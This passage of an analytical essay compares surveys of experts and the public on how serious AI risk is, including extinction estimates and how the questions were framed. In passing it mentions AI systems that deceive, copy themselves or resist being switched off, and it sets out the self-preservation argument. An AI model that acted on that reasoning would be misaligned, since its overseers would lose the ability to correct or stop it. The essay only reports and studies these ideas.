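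Loss of control has no single place on this list. The nearest entry is AI misalignment, which is outside the top five for average severity. But the experts thought cost-effective safeguards would cut its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. That 17% is higher than the figure for false information, which is in the top five. "Dangerous capabilities" also covers systems that deceive people, copy themselves or pursue the wrong goals, along with people misusing these abilities. And a race between developers is dangerous largely because they might release systems they can't control. An expert whose main fear was loss of control could reasonably have given high ratings to all three.

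With safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Adding these figures would not give the chance that AI causes some catastrophe, because one event could fall under several headings.

Even people given the same written definitions can understand a risk differently. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and when the experts had to say who was responsible for it, they disagreed about whether it meant harm to the systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts. Ordinary surveys give respondents much less guidance than this panel had.

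The AI experts and the public differ mainly in how they rank risks to jobs and rights. Neither discrimination nor unemployment made the experts' top five for severity, whereas rights, bias and jobs led the answers in AXA's survey. Both groups worry about misuse by bad actors, which is near the top of the experts' list and one of the main fears in Public First's poll. The experts did take unemployment seriously, judging that it and inequality would be hard to reduce. They also considered the general public highly vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks.

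Some of this difference may come from the two surveys asking different questions. The Delphi panel had to imagine how severe each risk could become, up to a million deaths or more, while AXA's respondents said what worried them. A person can expect an AI-designed weapon to do far more damage than automation and still worry more about automation, because automation is more likely to affect them.

### Harms that surveys count under other headings

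Surveys can also record a fear about AI under another entry, such as misinformation or cyber risks, which lowers AI's rank. The table shows which entry a respondent with each fear might choose on the United Nations' 2024 list and AXA's 2025 list. These matches are partly a matter of judgement.

| Harm that AI might do | United Nations, 2024 | AXA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Mis- and disinformation | Cybersecurity |
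| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity breakdown | Cybersecurity |
| New weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, or biorisks | New security threats and terrorism |
| Job losses | No close match | Risks related to the future of work |
| Bias and misuse of data | No close match | Ethical risks regarding the use of technology |
| Concentration of power | Technology-driven power concentration | No close match |
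| Loss of control | No close match | Perhaps smart and autonomous systems |

A survey can also classify the same harm under different risks from year to year. In 2025 AXA treated misinformation campaigns as a reason for choosing cybersecurity. In 2026 it counted the spread of information and polarisation on social media as part of social fragmentation, according to El Español. More AI-produced propaganda could therefore raise the rank of cybersecurity one year and social fragmentation the next, without adding votes for AI.

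AI's rank could depend on which related risks a list counts separately. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) ranks misinformation fourth, AI fifth and cyber insecurity eighth over the next ten years. If the Forum merged misinformation and AI into one entry, it should rank fourth or higher, because respondents rate severity and should consider the merged entry at least as severe as the worse of its two parts. Adding cyber insecurity might raise it further.

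AI's fifth place understates how much harm respondents expect from AI in total. But merging AI with misinformation and hacking into one entry would overstate it, because people spread lies and broke into computers long before chatbots existed. Nobody knows what share of the concern about misinformation is concern about AI.

Bundling can also raise AI's rank when people choose threats instead of rating them, because a single entry collects votes from people with different fears. Suppose half of AXA's 2026 experts had put AI among their five risks. Of the whole panel, 17% would then have chosen it mainly because of rights, bias and data, and 14% mainly because of jobs. If AXA had listed these separately, perhaps neither would have come near first place. But someone with both fears could have chosen both, so splitting AI up would not necessarily reduce its total votes. Chapman University's survey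 listed several AI fears separately, and two of them reached the top ten.

AI may have risen to first place among AXA's experts partly because related risks lost their separate entries in the survey. In 2025, the ethics of technology and the future of work each had their own entry. AXA's experts in the Americas ranked technology ethics eighth, and those in Africa ranked the future of work tenth. The 2026 list added social fragmentation but was still five entries shorter, so at least six of the old entries had been dropped or merged with others. If the entries for ethics and work were among them, people with those worries would have had good reason to choose AI instead. That would be consistent with the main reasons for choosing AI in 2026, which were rights, bias and jobs. It would not explain why concern about AI also rose in the UN's survey.

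Some fears about AI could be counted under other headings, but a UN respondent who feared loss of control had no entry to choose except AI. If most of the UN's respondents had expected AI to escape human control and cause enormous harm, AI would probably have scored higher. It ranked 12th in 2026, so fear of an AI takeover was probably not widespread among them.

### Agreeing on the rank but not on the danger

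AXA's experts and existential-risk researchers both rank AI first, but the reasons the experts gave show that at most some of them share Ord's main fear.

Fear of an AI takeover was the main reason for at most 19% of the AXA experts who chose AI in 2026, assuming that each gave one main reason and that none expressed this fear through one of the top three options. Of these experts, 62% named either jobs or rights, bias and data, which leaves 38% for all other reasons. Unexplainable decisions came third, so any lower-ranked reason can account for at most half of that 38%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 18% for the public.

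Ord and most of AXA's experts seem to fear different dangers from AI, because different changes would reassure them. If engineers proved that no AI system could ever escape human control, Ord's estimate for AI would fall steeply, because it depends on the chance of losing control. Most of AXA's experts would still have their main reason for choosing AI. If governments instead ended biased automated decisions and found work for everyone whom AI replaced, many of AXA's experts might drop AI from their lists, but Ord would have little reason to change his estimate.

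The groups could still support the same policies if those policies are described vaguely. Among AXA's experts, 40% considered stronger regulation a useful response to AI and 36% chose better risk governance, according to Infobae. Many existential-risk researchers would agree. But a law against algorithmic discrimination would do little to prevent an AI takeover, and a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would save few jobs. Anyone who cites AXA's result as support for mandatory testing is assuming that the experts had a takeover in mind.

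The World Economic Forum also attributes AI's high place on its ten-year list to worries about labour markets, societies and security. Security could include loss of control, though it more naturally suggests cyberattacks and weapons. Respondents may rank AI higher over the longer period because they expect unemployment to become much worse within ten years, so the higher rank doesn't show that they expect an existential catastrophe in that time.

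These meanings may overlap. AXA asked people for their main concern, and someone who named jobs may also fear an AI takeover. Many of Public First's respondents described AI taking control, so at least some of the public share the researchers' central fear. The gap between AI and climate change in AXA's survey may also have been small enough that a minority with this fear decided which came first.

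The reasons for worrying about AI are also connected. Existential-risk researchers worry about loss of control partly because developers can't predict what a system will do by examining its internals. This is the black box problem, which AXA's respondents named third. The AI experts in the Delphi study put power centralisation among the most severe risks, and 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration just below power-seeking AI. Someone who starts by worrying about opaque decisions or powerful companies may end up with much the same fears as a researcher whose first concern is extinction.

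This reply is more convincing about causes than about outcomes. A woman who objects to the black box effect because a bank refused her a loan without explanation has noticed the same flaw as a researcher who fears that a system could hide its plans. A right to appeal to a human might satisfy her, but it would do nothing about the researcher's fear.

"Taking control" also has more than one meaning. Brice Teinturier of Ipsos spoke of a fear of "dispossession" that he saw in both individuals and nations. L'ADN connects this with European worries about relying on foreign technology and on AI to do people's thinking. Someone with these worries might well say that AI is taking control, and mean that a few American companies supply the software their country runs on. Public First's result shows that fear of losing control extends well beyond existential-risk researchers, but it doesn't measure how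 many people have in mind a system that nobody could switch off.

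## How much depends on who counts as a specialist?

AI researchers know the technology better than executives or philosophers do, but two sets of surveys appear to give opposite accounts of how dangerous they think it is. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk. When the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, the median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the newest edition.

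### The greatest worries of AI researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe the UCL survey. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive, and analysed 4,260 responses. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The respondents included scientists from other fields who used AI as a tool and social scientists who studied it.

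The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories, putting some in two or three. The table shows the six most common worries that name a specific problem, along with the categories closest to existential risk.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
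| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

More researchers named hype as their greatest worry than named existential risk. But the 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories, since a person who fears losing control of AI could fall under any of the last five. Those five add up to 12%, which probably overstates the share who feared catastrophe, because one answer could appear in several categories and some answers expressed no such fear. The 12% may also leave out some fears of catastrophe, since someone whose greatest fear was a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen would probably count under malicious use.

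The researchers' worries were close to the public's. Given a list of possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed more on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, which only 9% of the researchers believed, compared with 28% of the British public. The comparison is loose because the public figures come from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, while the researchers worked in 92 countries. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere. Most AI researchers' fears about AI seem closer to those of AXA's insurance staff than to Ord's.

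Asking people an open question about one worry is a good way to learn what preoccupies them, but it can't show how probable they think anything is. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10%, be certain that criminals are already using AI, and truthfully answer "criminals". Another might put extinction at 0.1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad. So the share of AI researchers who consider extinction fairly probable could be higher or lower than the 3%.

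O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, which makes this conclusion doubtful, although the team did not define AGI. Few of the people who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but they were more likely to do so than those who did not think it inevitable (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

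### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The most general version of the extinction question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it, so a minority must have given very high figures.

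AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents other versions of the question. One added a hundred-year limit, and another asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to the version about control was 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, though the general question already covers every such catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that specifying how a disaster would happen makes it seem more likely, even to AI researchers. YouGov found something similar when it asked the public about extinction in general and then about extinction by AI.

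The earlier editions also found a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* compares this with a survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which a similar question had a median answer of 2%.

AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers.

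Opinion may have changed much less than the median, which seems to have doubled. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of respondents in 2023 answered 10% or more, depending on the question, so a small increase in that share would have been enough to move the median. The 2024 mean is only about two percentage points above the 2023 mean for the general question. The 2024 figure may also combine several versions of the question, and only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, compared with 15% in 2023. More researchers probably give high estimates now, but the two medians are a poor measure of the increase.

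Retellings have already simplified the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe, describes the median view as roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI "kills us all" if its development continues. But the question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Grace warns that respondents may have assigned only a small part of their probability to literal extinction, since some wrote in other dangers and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The forecasting tournament counted only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors, so its 3% and AI Impacts' 10% are estimates of different things.

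### How both sets of results can be true

Suppose every AI researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity and was almost certain to help criminals. AI Impacts would correctly report a median of 5%, and the UCL team might find, also correctly, that none of them named extinction as their greatest worry.

Many AI researchers expect AI to bring benefits but also worry about serious harm. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to have good results than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For each of 11 harmful scenarios, at least a third of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the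 share among the public.

The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers in a small October 2026 poll, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 8% thought it not at all plausible. Yet most respondents saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

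The two sets of results are consistent, but it is still odd that so few people who see a 5% chance of the end of humanity name it as their greatest worry. They may not really believe their own estimate, or they may expect the end to be far off. Or they may care more about harm they can already see, like the American voters who thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not count it among their top two political issues.

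Anchoring on whole percentages may have raised the estimates, as it may have in the tournament's public survey. Grace doubts that this happened often, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant something tiny. This is a good reply to the idea that the median is thousands of times too high, but it doesn't show that anyone thought hard about the answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which takes only rough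 numbers.

Some experts decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. A median leaves out this last group, though their answer may be the most defensible.

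These surveys also don't show where AI researchers would rank AI among threats to humanity, because they cover only AI. The researchers' median of 5% or 10% for AI is far above Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, but they might give nuclear war an equally high estimate, as the college graduates in the tournament's public survey did.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worried?

AI researchers may disagree about existential risk from AI partly because only some of them have studied the arguments for worrying about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. About 9%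 of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported his project.

Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it went wrong. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and took catastrophic risks more seriously. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the two camps overlap.

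Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Similarly, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, thought that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

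Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is plausible for scepticism about the problem of switching an AI system off. The usual argument is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A researcher who has never heard this argument may see no difficulty in switching a system off, and may become more worried after hearing it.

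But concern could also lead people to acquire the knowledge. Worried researchers read about AI safety and learn its terms, while those who find the premise silly have little reason to. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than others do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The safety researchers in Field's sample also strengthen the pattern, because they know the terms from their work and disagreed most that the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

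The link is also weak, although Field describes it as strong in his conclusion. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Part of Field's survey could help separate the two explanations. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got that far. So reading one argument does not quickly make sceptics worried. But the reading took only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show what a year of study would do.

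AI Impacts asked a much larger sample how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little" gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. The gap would probably be wider if studying the subject reliably caused alarm, or if alarm reliably led people to study it. Among ordinary AI researchers, concern seems only modestly related to how much they have thought about the subject, though those who have thought about it a lot may not know the safety literature.

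### Selection effects

Karger and colleagues found that about 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People involved in effective altruism tend to give AI a high priority, so part of the gap between specialists and superforecasters may reflect which specialists took part.

Excluding the 42% of specialists who had been to a meetup could make a large difference to the median estimate. If all of them had given higher estimates than every other specialist, the median without them would fall to a figure that 71% of the original group had exceeded. The real effect is surely smaller, because opinion is never divided so neatly, but the group is too large to ignore.

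Attending a meetup doesn't make someone's estimate wrong. A specialist may have spent years studying catastrophes, become worried, and only then looked for others who shared the worry. Superforecasters aren't a neutral sample either. They earned their title on questions about the next few months or years, where it often works to expect little change. That habit could mislead them about something without precedent.

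People who build AI select themselves too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the surveys' estimates of catastrophe. People convinced that AI will kill everyone have a good reason not to build it, and their absence would lower the average. But people who are optimistic about what AI will be able to do may also think it more dangerous, as the UCL survey's believers in AGI did.

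A small or hand-picked sample can produce almost any answer. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general version, and its median answer was in the 40–60% band before the event began. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. Smartmania notes that Palisade acknowledges finding people through its own contacts and overrepresenting members of safety teams. The interviews are evidence that some people with inside knowledge are very worried, but they don't measure how common that worry is among their colleagues.

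### Funding and framing

Critics of AI Impacts think its results are biased as well. The organization has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both promote effective altruism, and Scientific American reports that some researchers suspect the funding influenced the questions. Dietterich declined a 2023 invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, objecting that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

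Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences because it left out the main ones on AI and ethics. She also suspected that the sample was more junior because busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she did.

On funding, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey's funding goes to respondents, who receive $50 each so that people without strong opinions will take part too. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely. A subtler worry remains, which is that a headline figure for extinction exists because people interested in extinction chose to ask about it. Grace responds that at least one survey should ask.

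Her replies about who takes part are stronger. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have declined because of the extinction questions. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to respond, but only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. The median is still 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject, who can hardly have joined to raise the alarm. Dietterich did leave because of the questions, but only about 15% of the people who looked at the first pages left without answering.

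Framing is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts' results show that wording matters. Half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and the rest were asked about extinction first, which limits bias from question order. But the median was still 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general one, so the two figures are best treated as rough indications of the same opinion.

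The UCL survey has weaknesses of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited. They also left out about a fifth of the completed surveys, which AI Impacts criticises. They argue that policymakers should deal with existing risks rather than speculate about future ones, and their questions suit that view, just as AI Impacts' questions suit its own interest. AI Impacts took more trouble to measure who didn't respond, while the UCL team gave people more freedom to say what they worry about.

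### Do track records settle whom to believe?

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the tournament's questions about events up to mid-2025 and found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Their overall accuracy therefore gives no strong reason to trust one group's extinction estimates over the other's. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more.

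The specialists deserve some credit for this. Anyone who gave a low estimate of extinction risk because they doubted AI progress should now raise that estimate.

But correcting the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress would not raise their risk estimates to the specialists' level. When they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction rose only to 1%, while the AI specialists had given 3% in the tournament without that assumption. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and none of the questions resolved by 2025 tested that.

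Comparing individuals doesn't settle the matter either. The Institute found that the better short-run forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Participants who were very worried about AI and those who weren't had made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the events of those years could hardly have proved either group right.

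## Do arguments, information and events change the rankings?

Arguments and news can make people more worried about AI, but there is much less evidence that they raise its rank relative to other threats. The clearest changes in AI's rank came after ChatGPT was released, but the timing is the only evidence that the release caused them.

### Four months of debate

The 2022 forecasting tournament should have been a good place to change minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers tried to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Superforecasters and specialists worked in separate groups at first and only later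 debated each other.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants, even though they exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. They disagreed most about AI.

Karger and colleagues would find the participants' continued disagreement puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise each estimate by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Two such people who respect each other's judgement should move closer merely on learning that they disagree. The researchers think participants probably looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant dates, where they ran little risk of being embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI, whose forecasts were extreme only for distant dates, also overestimated other people's long-range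 forecasts for AI.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. An unbiased forecaster who expects AI to be fairly safe for a decade and then become very dangerous would also make moderate short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. The evidence is about the worried participants, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

There are also more practical explanations. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and wanted to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. His main success was with a participant who was mystified by how an AI could understand cause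 and effect. After McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the man began to think the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other doubts that they never got round to discussing. Fatigue may also have mattered, since the two sides met after months of work and no longer had to post in the discussions.

People also reject the case for worrying about AI at different points, so a good answer to one objection may persuade few of them. Field asked machine-learning experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that current methods don't lead to general AI, and another said that the most pressing danger is unethical companies rather than evil AI.

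More time might not have helped, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 barely moved after a median of 80 hours.

If the superforecasters had adopted the specialists' estimates for AI, its rank among extinction risks would not have changed, because both groups already ranked it above nuclear war. But AI would have passed nuclear war as the more likely cause of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

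Other people's estimates can be more persuasive than their arguments. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. He lowered it to 20–25% after seeing the tournament's results because he respected the participants' expertise and track records, although he thought the sceptics' arguments were weak.

### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

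Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Half of these 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired and 4% were undergraduates. Almost half said they had already heard or read a great deal about the topic or knew it at expert level.

The 89 respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Before the event, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on making extinction risk from AI a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

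The change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

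The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence, because it comes from two people. The rest of the pattern makes sense, since people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. Before the event, people who knew the subject well gave estimates similar to those of newcomers, so knowing more about the arguments did not go with greater worry in this audience. But people who had studied the arguments and dismissed them probably did not attend.

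The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. People who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked what they heard were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the talk's effect. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator. The second survey came straight after the event, so it's unknown whether the newcomers kept their new estimates.

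The audience was unusual even for Harvard, where about 40% of 273 undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement. In a July 2023 national poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed.

Kestin and Soares did not ask about the probability of other catastrophes, so their study can't show whether AI's rank changed. People who put the danger from AI at around 50% probably already ranked it first when Soares began to speak.

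### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), both political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

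Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductory texts, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

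The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of that rise after correcting for the number of hypotheses they tested.

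Reading headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is some evidence that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. But the third and largest experiment did not replicate that result. In all of its groups, including the control group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

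In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. She is right to be cautious, because five headlines are very different from years of news coverage.

The experiments also didn't test effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts them as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A person can worry about both extinction and biased decisions, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget.

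Hoes and Gilardi's main results show that warnings can raise readers' concern about an AI catastrophe. But the study compared AI's dangers with one another, so these results don't show whether readers would then rank AI above nuclear war.

### Why might warnings fail to raise AI's rank?

AI still ranked low with the public after more than two years of prominent warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The public considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

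Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation of AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they increased after news stories linking AI to suicide.

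Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first can't explain why AI ranks below nuclear war, which is also a reminder of death. The third is more convincing, because nobody has memories of anything like an AI takeover. By contrast, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear war in 1983, many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

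These results don't contradict the Zurich experiments. A headline can make someone think a catastrophe is more plausible without making them want to do anything about it. In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who expected extinction made AI a political priority.

### The finite pool of worry

Some psychologists think people have a finite pool of worry, so that greater concern about one threat leaves less for others. If so, a war or a pandemic could lower AI's rank even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

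In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) compared this idea with its opposite, "crowding in", in which people who want strong action against one threat also want it against another. (This is Ann Bostrom of the University of Washington, not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.) In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the researchers randomly assigned 3,203 American adults to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them saw a list of six policies, three for each threat, and ticked those they supported.

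The results gave some support to both ideas. People who had answered questions about the coronavirus or climate change were more likely to support policies against that threat. But people who supported action against one threat also tended to support action against the other. Perhaps some people worry more in general, and people also give more weight to whatever they have just been thinking about.

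Every group in the experiment answered questions about at least one of the two threats, so the coronavirus questions may have reduced support for climate policies, or the climate questions may have increased it. Only a reduction would show that one worry had crowded out another.

Changes in rankings are even harder to interpret. A threat can rise in a ranking only when another falls, even if people become more worried about all of them. When pandemics replaced climate change at the top of AXA's expert ranking in 2020, the experts may have been just as worried about climate change as before.

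Rising fear of war does not seem to have reduced concern about AI. War and AI both rose in the UN's ranking between 2024 and 2026, and both were near the top of Chapman's list of fears. Biological risks and pandemics fell in the UN's ranking, which may be because war and AI took attention from them or because people worried less about pandemics as Covid-19 moved further into the past.

### Did ChatGPT change AI's place?

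AI jumped in AXA's expert ranking in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That jump lasted, unlike the rise of pandemics in 2020.

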